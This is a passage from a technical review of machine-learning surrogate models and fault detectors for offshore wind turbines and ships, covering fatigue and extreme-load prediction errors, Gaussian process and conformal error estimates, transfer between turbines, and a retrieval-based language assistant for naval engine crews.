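The direction of an error matters greatly in fatigue prediction. In sea conditions similar to those in its training data, DeepOJamba underestimated the average fatigue load for all eight loads. The shortfall was 1.7% for sideways bending at the tower base and 19.7% for the sideways shear force at the seabed. Stamou and colleagues attribute much of this to the network flattening rapid peaks, which removes some of the load cycles that cause damage. They advise designers to calibrate each load separately or make an explicit allowance for under-prediction.

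A worked example shows why a 20% shortfall is serious. Under the cube rule for steel, if a surrogate predicts every load 20% too low, the calculated damage is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

of the true damage, or about 51%. Fatigue life is inversely proportional to damage, so a predicted life of 50 years is really

$$50 \times 0.512 \approx 26 \text{ years}.$$

A designer who needs the tower to last 25 years would believe it could last twice that long, when it had almost no margin. The effect is even larger for turbine blades. Stamou and colleagues use an exponent of 10 for composite blade roots, and with that exponent the same 20% shortfall would mean that a blade root predicted to last 50 years would last about five.

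It is tempting to put the errors from a benchmark into this formula, but that would be a mistake. The formula needs to know whether each load is too high or too low, and an aggregate error leaves this out. Consider a tower that experiences just two conditions, equally often and with equal true loads:

| Errors in the two predicted loads | Relative error $E$ | Calculated damage as a share of true damage |
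|---|---|---|
| Both 20% too low | 20% | 51% |
| One 20% too low, one 20% too high | 20% | 112% |
| Both 20% too high | 20% | 173% |

The same relative error can result from predicting half the true damage or nearly twice that damage. The transfer error of 0.423 therefore cannot be converted into a number of lost years, even though the surrogates mostly predicted too low.

The benchmark's overall errors also give every test row the same status, whether the weather in it is common or rare. Over a tower's life, a condition that occurs every week may use up more of the steel than a harsher one that occurs once a decade. The correct calculation weights the damage $D_i$ in each condition by a factor $w_i$ for how often that condition occurs:

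$$D_{\text{life}} = \sum_i w_i D_i.$$

Ribeiro and colleagues published these weights with the dataset, so anyone can use them to compare a surrogate's predicted lifetime damage with the simulator's for each slice. This comparison would be more useful to a designer than a rank.

### More simulations, or more physics

The simplest remedy for missing weather conditions is to simulate them. Each wind speed in FLOATBench takes 294 simulations per tower, or roughly 294 hours of processor time. The lowest and highest wind speeds together make up about 9% of a tower's simulations. A developer who knows that a turbine will operate in winds from 3 to 25 metres per second has little reason to leave the ends of that range out of the training data. Extrapolation is harder to avoid with changes that nobody planned for, such as a new tower shape or a revised control system. Rare extreme loads are a separate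 difficulty, because even a simulator produces few examples of them.

Physics-informed training is a more ambitious remedy. *Estimating Hydrodynamic Coefficients for Floating Offshore Structures from Movement Data* (2026) explains the basic idea: a neural network represents the solution of a differential equation, and the equation becomes part of the error that training reduces. Take a floating platform that moves up and down by $u(t)$. A simple equation for its motion is

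$$M\ddot u + B\dot u + Cu = F(t),$$

where $M$ is the mass (including the water that moves with the platform), $B$ is the damping, $C$ is the stiffness due to buoyancy and $F(t)$ is the force from the waves. The dots stand for rates of change. With a network $\hat u$, developers could minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat u(t_i)-u_i\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M\ddot{\hat u}(t_k)+B\dot{\hat u}(t_k)+C\hat u(t_k)-F(t_k)\right)^2.$$

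The sum over $i$ is the usual mismatch with measured motions $u_i$. The sum over $k$ penalises motions that do not satisfy the equation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Calculating the penalty at a time $t_k$ requires no measurement at that time, so the equation still constrains the network where there are no examples. The method might therefore help outside the data.

There are three reasons for caution:

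- The equation has to remain correct in the new conditions. Damping that is roughly constant in small waves may change in large ones, and a penalty based on the old value would then push the network towards a wrong answer.
- The penalty acts only on the conditions that developers include in training. A network that obeys the equation in one sea state may break it in another.
- Some surrogates have no suitable equation. No differential equation directly links the average wind speed over ten minutes to a damage equivalent load, which comes from counting cycles afterwards. The method fits a surrogate like DeepOJamba, which predicts motions and forces over time, better than it fits those in FLOATBench.

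*Bridging ocean wave physics and deep learning* (2025) partly addresses the problem of changing sea states. It trains a physics-informed neural operator, a network meant to handle a whole family of cases, to reconstruct the sea surface from a few buoy measurements. The network worked across a broad range of wave conditions when checked against simulated waves. According to the paper, standard physics-informed networks do not manage this. This is useful, but such performance can come from broad training data and is not in itself evidence of extrapolation.

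*A Physics Prior-Guided Dual-Stream Attention Network for Motion Prediction* (2025) tests predictions outside the training conditions more directly, using the motion of a flexible breakwater. Physical knowledge guided the network's design, a looser approach than adding an equation to the training error. In each of five sea states absent from the training data, the network's error was 7% to 19% lower than that of the next-best model.

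This improvement is real but modest compared with the error increases in FLOATBench. If an error grows sixfold outside the training range, reducing it by 19% still leaves it almost five times as large as it was inside that range. The comparison with other models also does not show how much the network's own error grew between familiar and unfamiliar seas, which an engineer would need to know before trusting it in new conditions.

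### What would settle the question

The most informative experiment would test both kinds of surrogate on the same turbine and exclude wide ranges of wind and wave conditions from training. For instance, developers could train on winds from 6 to 20 metres per second and test at every speed up to 25. They would have to choose their surrogate before looking at the results for the excluded conditions. For each part of the structure, they should report the error in lifetime damage and whether it is an over- or underestimate.

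If the error grew slowly with distance from the training data, designers could allow for small extrapolations with an extra safety margin. If it jumped within the first metre per second, as FLOATBench suggests it might, the surrogate would be usable only inside its training range. Developers could then have the tool check each input against the boundary of the training data and send any case outside it to the simulator. This check does not rely on the surrogate's estimate of its own error, but it would still miss extrapolation in variables left out of it, such as wave direction.

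The fair test of physics-informed training is to train the same network on the same data with and without the physics, and compare how much each version's error grows outside the training range. Comparing different networks cannot separate the effect of the physics from that of other design differences.

Even perfect results in these experiments would only be verification. Validation would require measurements from real turbines in weather outside the training data. *Data-Driven Surrogate-Model for Real-Time Loads Prediction in Floating Wind Farms* proposes retraining on about a year of representative operating data, or training and validating the surrogate in a wind tunnel. A year of measurements at sea would be a good test of the surrogate in ordinary conditions if the developers held some out of the retraining, chosen by weather instead of at random.

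## Rare extreme loads and a model's estimate of its own error

The loads that determine whether a structure survives are so rare that a surrogate model's training data may contain few or no examples of them. Some surrogates return an error estimate with every prediction. If engineers could trust these estimates, they could use the surrogate in routine conditions and run the full simulator whenever the estimated error was large.

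### Loads beyond the record

Offshore designers commonly work with two extreme loads. The 1% load has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year, and a structure should withstand it without serious damage. The structure should also withstand the 0.01% load without collapsing, even if parts of it fail. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one load above the 1% level is $1-0.99^{25}$, or about 22%. For the 0.01% level, it is about 0.25%.

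Weather records are too short to contain many of the storms that cause extreme loads. In *Sequential Design for the Efficient Estimation of Offshore Structure Failure Probability*, Speers, Jonathan and Tawn (2025) found 976 storms, or about 26 a year, with a significant wave height above 4 metres in 38 years of reconstructed hourly sea conditions off Albany, Western Australia. At that rate, a load with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year is exceeded about once in 2,600 storms, and one with a 0.01% chance about once in 260,000. Engineers therefore have to extrapolate statistically from the records and then work out how the structure would respond to storms nobody has recorded.

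The probability of failure in a storm combines these two parts:

$$p=\int P(R>r\mid x)\,f(x)\,dx.$$

Here $x$ describes the sea conditions, $f(x)$ is how likely they are, $R$ is the structure's largest response and $r$ is the response at which it fails. $R$ is random even for a fixed $x$, because the same wave height and period can produce many different sequences of waves. The conditions that contribute most to the probability of failure are severe enough to cause it without being too rare, and they need not be extreme in every respect. For a monopile that Speers and colleagues studied, the conditions most likely to cause failure combined a wave height expected once in 50 years with a steepness expected once a year.

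Small errors in the predicted loads can change this probability a lot. Suppose the 1% load on a mooring line is 100 tonnes, and every further 20 tonnes is ten times less likely:

$$P(L>l)=0.01\times 10^{-(l-100)/20}.$$

Suppose a structure is designed for the load that has a 0.01% chance of being exceeded each year. If that load is 140 tonnes and the probability falls tenfold with every additional 20 tonnes, a surrogate model that predicts every load 10% too low will give the designer 126 tonnes. The chance of exceeding 126 tonnes is 0.05% a year, five times the intended probability. If the 0.01% load is instead 120 tonnes and the probability falls tenfold with every 10 tonnes, the designer will work with 108 tonnes, and the true probability will be 16 times the intended one. Safety factors can absorb a 10% error, but that leaves less margin for everything else.

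### How a Gaussian process estimates its error

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that returns a bell curve of plausible values instead of a single number. It starts from an assumption about how strongly the loads in two conditions $x$ and $x'$ vary together, which developers write as a kernel. A common choice is

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the variation in load and $\ell$ is the distance over which loads stay similar. The calculation then has four steps:

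1. Run the simulator in $n$ conditions and collect the results in a list $y$, measured from an assumed average.
2. Calculate the kernel for every pair of simulated conditions, which gives a matrix $K$, and between each of them and the new condition $x_*$, which gives a list $k_*$.
3. Predict the load as $\mu(x_*)=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$, where $\sigma^2$ is the random scatter in the results and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a weighted sum of the simulated results.
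4. Calculate the variance as $v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$. The more closely the simulated conditions resemble the new one, the more this subtracts from the initial uncertainty.

For example, take a single simulation at a wave height of 6 metres, which gave a load 8 units above the assumed average. With $s=10$, $\ell=2$ metres and no scatter, the results are:

| Wave height | Predicted load above average | Standard deviation |
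|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 8.0 | 0 |
| 7 m | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 m | 1.1 | 9.9 |

Far from the data, the prediction returns to the assumed average and the standard deviation rises almost to its starting value of 10. The larger standard deviation is a warning that the prediction is uncertain, which is an advantage over a surrogate that returns a number for a 10-metre sea with no warning.

However, the formula for the variance uses only the locations of the simulations and $s$, $\ell$ and $\sigma$, not the simulated loads $y$. Developers usually fit these three parameters to the same few results. If they set $\ell$ to 4 metres in the example, the standard deviation at 7 metres falls from 4.7 to 2.5 with no new simulations.

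### Choosing the next simulation

Developers can use the variance to decide where to run the simulator next, a method known as active learning. High variance alone is a poor guide, since it would send many simulations to seas that are harmless or practically impossible. Speers and colleagues therefore also considered the estimated contribution $\hat c(x)$ of each condition to the failure probability, which is the chance of failure in that condition multiplied by how likely the condition is. They ran each new simulation where the score

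$$U(x)=\lambda\log v(x)+(1-\lambda)\log\hat c(x)$$

was highest. A weight $\lambda$ near 1 favours exploring unfamiliar conditions, and a weight near 0 favours refining the estimate where failure already looks likely.

They first tested this on an artificial structure that resonated in two separate kinds of sea and had a known failure probability of 0.13%. The Gaussian process used 144 evaluations spread over the whole range and another 100 chosen using the score. Over 100 repeats, its typical error was about 9% of the true probability. A more traditional sampling method, which takes a random walk through the conditions that contribute most to failure, had an error of about 17% after 2,100 evaluations. Each evaluation estimates the chance of failure in one sea state and requires repeated simulations, so both methods need more computation than these counts suggest.

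The saving depended on the choice of $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was low, the method tended to keep returning to one dangerous region without finding the other. The best values were between about 0.6 and 0.9, or between about 0.2 and 0.35 when the team replaced the variance in the score with a measure of how much a new simulation would reduce uncertainty everywhere. The team identified these ranges by comparing the results with the true answer, which a designer does not have. Speers and colleagues conclude that the slower sampling method is more reliable when the right weight is unknown.

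The more realistic test, on the Albany monopile, had only one dangerous region. Both methods had typical errors of roughly 4–6%, but the Gaussian process needed about a tenth as many evaluations as the other method, and a wider range of weights worked. However, a designer may not know in advance how many dangerous regions there are.

Fatigue damage is easier to estimate with active learning than extreme loads are, because it adds up over many ordinary conditions. Individual errors can partly cancel, and missing one storm matters little, whereas it can ruin an estimate of the extreme load. In *On long-term fatigue damage estimation for a floating offshore wind turbine*, Liu, Ferri and colleagues (2023) started with eight representative sea states for each of four wind-speed ranges and added simulations where the predicted damage was uncertain. They report an error of 0.2% in long-term damage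 with about ten times fewer simulations.

### Wave impacts on a ferry

Wave impacts are especially hard to predict because similar waves can hit a ship with very different force. *Design loads for wave impacts* (van Essen and Seyffert, 2025) presents Probabilistic Adaptive Screening, which uses a fast, simplified simulation to find waves that might be dangerous and obtains the actual impact force for only a few of them.

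For water coming over the bow of a 190-metre ferry, the fast simulation calculated how high the waves rose relative to the bow. An earlier method by the same researchers assumed that ranking the waves by this height also ranked them by the force they caused, and used a Gaussian process to estimate how often each force would occur. If the two rankings differ, some of the waves that cause the largest forces never get a detailed simulation, and the estimate is too low.

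The new method replaces the Gaussian process with a copula, a function that describes how the ranks of two quantities are related. It fits the copula to the pairs of wave height and force obtained so far and uses it to draw a plausible force for every high wave in the fast simulation. It then picks another wave from the largest gap in the sample and repeats these steps until the predictions stabilize.

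Van Essen and Seyffert compared both methods with 24 to 35 hours of model tests in each of two severe sea states. Each force below is the most probable largest force in one hour, in kilonewtons. Slamming is the impact of waves on the flared sides of the bow.

| Load and sea state | Model tests | Earlier method | New method | Waves sampled by new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water on deck, heavy | 1,850 | 550 | 1,780 | 47 |
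| Water on deck, extreme | 4,920 | 2,790 | 4,840 | 59 |
| Slamming, heavy | 1,710 | 850 | 1,460 | 155 |
| Slamming, extreme | 2,440 | 1,140 | 2,560 | 160 |

The earlier method's estimates were 43% to 70% too low, while the new method's ranged from 15% too low to 5% too high. The comparison is slightly unfair to the earlier method, which had given accurate results in a pilot study that used a slower, more detailed screening simulation.

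The new method gives impressive results for so few samples, but they depend partly on its settings. For water on deck, the method considered only waves that rose at least 12 metres, and setting the minimum at 11 or 13 metres gave worse predictions. The researchers also found that a prediction could look stable and still change as they added samples, so a user who stopped at that point would have no sign that anything was wrong.

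The test also covers loads far more common than those with a 1% or 0.01% chance of being exceeded in a year. The largest force in an hour has about a 63% chance of exceeding the "most probable" value, and the method does not yet cover the different sea states in a lifetime. Van Essen and Seyffert took the forces from the model-test records instead of running detailed simulations, so the results don't include simulation errors.

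### Parametric roll

Ordinary neural networks give no error estimate, so users have to rely on their test results. Parametric roll is a good test because a ship can go from mild to violent rolling without an equally large change in the waves. As waves pass along the hull, they change how strongly the ship resists tilting. A simple equation for the roll angle $\phi$ is

$$\ddot\phi+2\zeta\omega_0\dot\phi+\omega_0^2\left(1+\epsilon\cos\omega_e t\right)\phi=0,$$

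where $\omega_0$ is the ship's natural roll frequency, $\zeta$ is the damping, $\omega_e$ is the frequency at which it meets waves and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change in resistance. Small rolls can grow quickly when $\omega_e$ is close to $2\omega_0$, for example when a ship with a 12-second roll period meets a wave every 6 seconds.

In *Learning Response-Statistic Shifts and Parametric Roll Episodes from Wave-Vessel Time Series*, Del Águila Ferrandis (2026) simulated a naval hull at 30 knots in three sea states, with significant wave heights of 3.5, 5.1 and 10.7 metres. Each sea state had 49 random wave sequences, 40 for training and nine for testing. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier moments, learned to predict the ship's vertical motion, pitch and roll from recent wave heights around the ship, without a label for the sea state.

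The network reproduced the timing of the motions in all three sea states, including the start and growth of large rolls. The simulated roll angles roughly followed a bell curve in the two milder seas, but in the roughest sea very large angles were much more common than in a bell curve. The network captured this change, and its predicted distribution was much closer to the simulated one than a fitted bell curve was.

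The model also systematically underestimated motions. The underestimates were most visible in the worst sea state and largest for roll, which is also where they are most dangerous. Del Águila Ferrandis points out that part of the increase in error is due to the motions being larger.

One attempted remedy was to give large motions more weight during training. The usual squared error for each true value $Y$ was multiplied by

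$$w(Y)=1+\beta\left(\frac{Y}{\sigma_Y}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the motion and $\beta$ sets the strength of the weighting. With $\beta=1$, an error at three standard deviations counts ten times as much as one near zero. Training without weights typically gave the best average accuracy but could underrepresent rare large rolls. Amplitude weighting gave the most balanced results across the sea states and motions.

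Weighting gives the extreme examples in the data more influence on training, but it can't add new ones. The simulations for each sea state total only about an hour, and the nine test runs total about 11 minutes. That is far too little to establish the probability of a rare roll angle, and del Águila Ferrandis does not claim to do so. The test runs also came from the same three sea states as the training runs, so the study does not show how the network would perform in other sea states.

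### Errors that the variance leaves out

The variance of a Gaussian process describes how far the surrogate may be from the simulator, but it does not cover physics missing from the simulator. Del Águila Ferrandis used a slow simulator that includes the viscosity of water, because simulators without it can greatly underestimate how much energy a rolling ship loses. A surrogate trained on a simulator without viscosity would predict rolls that are too large, and more simulations would reduce its variance almost to zero without correcting the error. Overestimating roll is at least a safe error, but a simulator that omits a load would cause an unsafe one.

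The smoothness assumption can also be wrong. Suppose a structure resonates in a narrow band of wave periods, and all the simulations use periods on either side of that band. A Gaussian process that has fitted a large $\ell$ to those results will predict a smooth curve across the resonance, with a small variance. Speers and colleagues chose a kernel that handles sudden changes better, but their method could still miss a dangerous region.

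It is also common to assume that the random scatter $\sigma$ is the same in all conditions. Singh, Dwight and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic surrogate modeling of offshore wind-turbine loads with chained Gaussian processes*, point out that turbulence causes much more variation in turbine loads in strong winds than in light ones. A single average value therefore tends to overstate the scatter in light winds and understate it in strong winds. They let the scatter vary with the conditions and compared the predictions with 100 repeated simulations at each of five wind speeds. The predicted averages were similar to those of a standard Gaussian process, but the predicted spread was significantly better.

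The probability of an extreme load depends strongly on the spread of the distribution. If a load follows a bell curve and the structure fails at 40 units above the mean, a standard deviation of 10 gives a failure probability of about 0.003%. A standard deviation of 12 gives about 0.04%, which is more than 13 times as high. An ordinary test of average accuracy would not reveal this difference.

Even a varying spread does not determine the shape of the distribution. In *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Efficient Estimation of Structural Response Distributions*, Flovik, Winter and Agrell (2025) of DNV used Gaussian processes to predict the distribution of a structure's responses in each hour of 25 years of weather. They wanted to estimate the 100th-highest response, which matters for whether a structure stays usable rather than whether it survives. They had to choose a type of distribution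 beforehand and tried three. The Gumbel distribution overestimated large responses, so they dropped it. The Weibull distribution gave the closest estimate, which was slightly too low. The Rayleigh estimate was too high, about equal to the simulator's 80th-highest response.

The Gaussian process could estimate its uncertainty about each distribution's parameters, but not the error from choosing the wrong distribution. Flovik and colleagues could see that error only because their simplified simulator was fast enough to run about 22 million times. They suggest that engineers who can't make this check try several reasonable distributions and use one of the more conservative results. This is sensible, though the choice of distribution would probably matter more for a 0.01% load, which lies much further into the tail.

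### Ensembles and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a group of models trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Where their predictions differ, at least some of them must be wrong, so developers use the spread between them as an error estimate. The method can be used with almost any model, including neural networks like the one for parametric roll.

Agreement among models is much weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that some are wrong, because they all learn from the same simulator and usually from the same range of conditions. Decision trees, for example, all level off at a similar load beyond the highest simulated wind speed, so their predictions stay close together while the error grows. Neural networks often disagree more outside the training data, but they are not guaranteed to.

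Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. Developers keep $n$ cases out of training and sort the model's absolute errors on them from smallest to largest. For a 90% range, they take the error in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up (the 90th of 99, for example), and add it to and subtract it from each new prediction. The range will contain the true value at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, if the new case and the $n$ held-out cases are exchangeable. In practice this usually means that they are random draws from the same conditions.

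This guarantee needs no assumption about smoothness or bell curves, but it holds only on average over all conditions. If 5% of cases are severe storms, a 95% range could miss the true load in every storm and still meet its guarantee. Very high confidence also takes a lot of data, since a 99.99% range needs at least 9,999 cases.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions shift. Errors measured in seas below 6 metres don't show how large the errors will be at 10 metres. If the set-aside cases include too few severe seas, developers can correct for this by giving those cases more weight, but they can't if there are none. If the true values came from a simulator, the range covers only the model's difference from that simulator, as with a Gaussian process.

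### Testing the error estimates

A fair test would use a simulator fast enough to calculate the true failure probability directly, as Speers and colleagues did. Researchers would withhold the most severe seas, fix every setting without looking at the true answer, and have each method give a 90% range for the load in each withheld sea. For each level of severity, they would count how often the range contained the true load. They would also compare the resulting 1% and 0.01% loads with the true ones. The structure should have more than one dangerous region, because Speers and colleagues found active learning least reliable in such cases. Long model tests like those on the ferry could then show how much error the simulator adds.

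If the ranges were reliable in the severe seas, an engineer could reasonably use the surrogate for cases with a narrow range and simulate the rest. If they were reliable only on average, the error estimate would still be useful for choosing simulations, because it would only need to rank conditions in roughly the right order. A poor ranking mostly wastes computer time, as long as some simulations also cover conditions that the surrogate predicts to be safe and the final probability comes from the simulator. Accepting a prediction without a simulation requires more, because the size of the error estimate must be right in the storms where there is least data to check it.

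## Fault detection and maintenance advice with few recorded failures

Condition monitoring uses sensor readings to judge the state of machinery, and structural health monitoring does the same for hulls, towers and foundations. Developers usually train a monitoring model on one machine over one period, but owners want to use it on other machines and for years afterwards. The model will stay reliable only if it can distinguish faults from other differences between machines and seasons.

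### Learning what normal looks like

Few operators have enough records of broken machines to train a fault detector on examples of both healthy and broken ones. Many detectors therefore learn only normal behaviour and flag departures from it. *Scalable failure prediction and anomaly filtering for offshore wind turbines* (Vervlimmeren et al., 2025) describes this approach as prominent in the field.

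Jonas and Meyer (2025), in *Fault Detection in New Wind Turbines with Limited Data*, use a typical detector. Its input is 12 hours of a turbine's operating log, with 11 quantities (such as wind speed, rotor speed, power and generator temperature) recorded every ten minutes, or 792 numbers in all. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network learns to compress the 792 numbers into 72 and then rebuild the originals. It trains only on healthy records, so it learns how the quantities normally vary together.
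2. For each new record, the detector measures the average difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. An overheating generator should give a large difference, because the network has never had to rebuild that combination of power and temperature.
3. The detector raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold $T = q_3 + 3(q_3 - q_1)$. A quarter of the errors on healthy validation records are below $q_1$, and three quarters are below $q_3$.

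For example, if $q_1$ is 0.02 and $q_3$ is 0.03, the threshold is 0.06. This threshold limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but because it is calculated without fault data, a real fault may not exceed it.

### False alarms when faults are rare

Suppose a machine has one faulty day in every 1,000. The detector raises an alarm on 95% of faulty days and on 2% of healthy ones. Over 1,000 machine-days, the expected numbers are

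$$1 \times 0.95 = 0.95 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 999 \times 0.02 \approx 20 \text{ false alarms}.$$

That is about 21 false alarms for each true one, so an engineer who responds to an alarm will find a fault less than 5% of the time. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9% of days, compared with 98% for this one. To reach one false alarm for each true one, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

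On a wind farm with 64 turbines, the same detector would give about nine false alarms a week and a true one about every 16 days. Crews would have to notice the true alarm among many others, since Walker, Rothon and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Monitoring for Large Language Models* that a typical offshore wind farm has hundreds of alarms a day.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait until a deviation persists. False alarms often come in runs, however, because a bad sensor or an unfamiliar operating condition lasts for days. Requiring two days in a row therefore helps less than it would if false alarms on different days were independent, in which case it would cut their rate from 2% to 0.04%. Waiting also leaves less warning time.

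*Development of a Residual-Based Anomaly Detection System with Persistence Logic* applies a persistence rule to fault detection in a ship's diesel generators. The monitoring data came from a real ship, but it had few fault records and their timing was unreliable, so the developers tested the detector on simulated faults. It detected these at various levels of severity, though real faults may look different.

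### Changes that hide or imitate a fault

Training records assumed to be healthy may include some from faulty equipment. If a bearing was already wearing out when the data were recorded, the detector will treat its temperature as normal. Italiano, Pettas and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering algorithms for multivariate wind farm SCADA data filtering*, tested automatic methods for removing abnormal records from the data of three offshore turbines. The methods differed considerably in accuracy and in how much data they kept. They all still needed an expert, though less than manual filtering does. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) describes the difficulty of isolating truly normal data as widely acknowledged but "rarely resolved".

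Sensors also drift. If a thermometer drifts five degrees low, an engine running five degrees too hot will look normal, and if it drifts high, a healthy engine will set off the alarm. *Domain-Adapted Power Curve for Cross-Farm Applications* (2026) reports sensor drift in four of 66 turbines in a single year. The farm's engineers identified the drift, and the paper leaves those records out of its evaluation. This was reasonable for a study of power output, but a detector in service has to cope with such records.

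A change of fuel or load can have the same effect as drift. An engine that burns a different fuel may have a different exhaust temperature at the same power, and a detector trained on the old fuel may report this as a fault. Operators can retrain the detector after each change, but if a fault develops at about the same time, the detector may learn the fault as normal.

For structures, temperature and marine growth cause a similar confusion. A common sign of damage is a change in the frequency at which a structure naturally sways, which in the simplest case is

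$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}},$$

where $k$ is the stiffness and $m$ is the moving mass. A crack that reduces the stiffness by 4% lowers the frequency by about 2%. Mussels and weed that add 4% to the moving mass lower it by almost the same amount. If a crew cleans off that growth while a crack is developing, the two effects can cancel and the frequency will not change at all. Steel also stiffens slightly in the cold, so a detector trained in summer may miss a small loss of stiffness in winter.

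Engineers can reduce this confusion by recording temperature and measuring several of the structure's vibration modes, because marine growth and a crack usually affect the modes differently. The training data still have to cover the seasons. *Machine learning for ship fuel consumption prediction from sensory data*, a study of one bulk carrier over about 16 months, warns that testing on randomly selected data gives overly optimistic results here too, since readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical. Testing on data from months after the training period avoids this problem.

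### Three offshore turbines of the same design

Even turbines of the same design can differ enough to make it difficult to transfer a model from one to another. Black, Häckell and Kolios (2025), in *Population-based structural health monitoring*, used field measurements from Wikinger, an offshore wind farm where only four of 64 turbines had strain gauges on their foundations. They wanted to estimate fatigue loads on the other turbines from ordinary operating data. This is load monitoring rather than fault detection, but it depends on the same kind of transfer.

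They used nine months of data from 2018 and 2019 for three of the turbines, which share a design but have foundations whose length varies with water depth. They trained a small neural network to predict the damage equivalent load on turbine 1, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on data from another turbine. The paper's method and results sections differ on which turbine this was, but the results are consistent with fine-tuning on turbine 3 and leaving turbine 2 out of training.

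In the table, $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average load. The fatigue error compares total predicted and measured loads.

| Turbine | $R^2$ before fine-tuning | $R^2$ after | Fatigue error before | Fatigue error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 22% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 19% | 6% |

Before fine-tuning, the model worked as well on turbine 3 as on the turbine it was trained on, but it was almost useless on turbine 2. Fine-tuning improved it on every turbine, but the error on turbine 2 still exceeded the 10% limit that Black and colleagues had set. By the paper's sign convention, all these errors are overestimates, which is the safe direction. However, the final model was least accurate at high loads, which matter most for fatigue.

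It would have been hard to predict which turbine a model would perform poorly on. The team had calculated how much the load records of each pair of turbines differed, and by that measure turbine 1 was slightly closer to turbine 2 than to turbine 3. Transfer also depended on direction, since a model trained on turbine 2 did about as well on the other two as on turbine 2 itself. An operator with strain gauges on only one turbine would have no way to check how well a model works on the others.

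### Seven turbines from seven farms

Jonas and Meyer tested a harder transfer, between different turbine models from the same manufacturer. They had field data from seven turbines, each in a different wind farm, though the paper does not describe the farms as offshore. For each of 28 pairs, they treated one turbine as new, with only one to eight weeks of training data, and used the other, which had a long record, to help.

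The study compared two ways of using the older turbine's detector on the new turbine. The first was to fine-tune the detector on the new turbine's data. The second, domain mapping, converts the new turbine's records to resemble the older turbine's, then applies the detector unchanged. This conversion could make a faulty record look healthy. To discourage this, training penalised the network if a record of an idle turbine no longer showed it idle after conversion, if a record at full power no longer showed full power, or if converting a record and then converting it back did not restore the original.

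The score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct alarms, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed ones. A perfect detector scores 100%, and the detector in the base-rate example would score about 9%.

| Data from the new turbine | Average score without help | Average change with fine-tuning | Average change with domain mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
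| 2 months | 84% | −9.8 points | −5.2 points |
| 1 month | 64% | +4.7 points | +10.3 points |
| 2 weeks | 51% | +9.3 points | +16.8 points |
| 1 week | 34% | +10.8 points | +15.2 points |

On average, borrowing from another turbine helped when data were scarce but did harm once the new turbine had two months of its own data. With one month of data, the effect of domain mapping ranged from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 65, and the score fell in eight of the 28 pairs. One of the six new turbines accounted for about two thirds of the total gain, and the average gain for the rest was about four points. Jonas and Meyer point out that an engineer cannot tell in advance which pairing will work, because that would require the data the new turbine lacks.

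A more basic limitation is that the study counts a result as correct if it matches that of a detector trained on the new turbine's full record. The incident logs did not record what had happened, so the researchers could not tell whether an alarm was a real fault. A detector could therefore score 100% while repeating every mistake of the fully trained one.

Roelofs et al. come closer to what an operator needs to know by reporting that transferred detectors flagged anomalies before real turbine failures. This shows that transfer can work, but a few successes do not establish a detection rate. Simpler tasks seem to transfer very well. In *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026), models that only check whether a vibration recording is usable were more than 99% accurate on unfamiliar turbines and farms without retraining. Spoiled recordings probably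 look much more alike across machines than recordings of healthy gearboxes do.

Most evidence from ships concerns fuel and power. Zhou, Pazouki and Murphy (2025) predicted the fuel consumption of a tuna fishing vessel with over 94% accuracy from a similar vessel's data, after allowing for differences in engine performance. In *From high-frequency sensors to noon reports* (2025), learning from another ship's detailed sensor data reduced the error in predicted shaft power by roughly 10% for sister vessels. These results are useful for planning voyages, but fault detection requires greater accuracy. A model with a 6% error cannot reliably reveal a fault that raises fuel consumption by 3%.

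### A language model for engine crews

After an alarm, the crew still has to find the cause and repair it. *EngineTalk*, which Maas, Smit and Linden presented at the EAAW naval engineering symposium in 2025, describes an assistant that helps crews of the Royal Netherlands Navy diagnose faults in diesel engines. Its language model answers questions using text retrieved from thousands of pages of manuals and several thousand maintenance records covering about ten years, and it links each answer to its source.

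Crews asked questions in Dutch, and the assistant's search favoured Dutch passages even when better English ones existed. The developers now have the system translate and rephrase each question, search with every version, and favour passages that several searches find. The manuals also cover propulsion arrangements that a given ship does not have, so the assistant must be told which ship it is on. The search rarely returned old maintenance records, probably because many were incomplete or poorly written.

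The evaluation was much weaker than the design. Maas and colleagues chose measures that included faithfulness (whether the retrieved passages support the answer) and factual correctness (whether the answer matches a known right one). They did not apply these measures, because representative test questions with validated answers were too hard to gather. Instead, they relied on feedback sessions, in which crew members were enthusiastic and agreed that they could find information much faster. The paper reports no data from operational use and no error rate.

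It does say that hallucinations "inevitably do occur", though not often enough to make the tool useless, and that the tool has particular difficulty with numbers such as valve pressures and oil temperatures. A crew member can judge whether an answer is quick and clear, but someone who has to ask for the correct valve pressure would find it hard to recognise a wrong one. The developers recognise the risk of automation bias and urge users to check the linked source.

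### Comparing an answer with repeated samples

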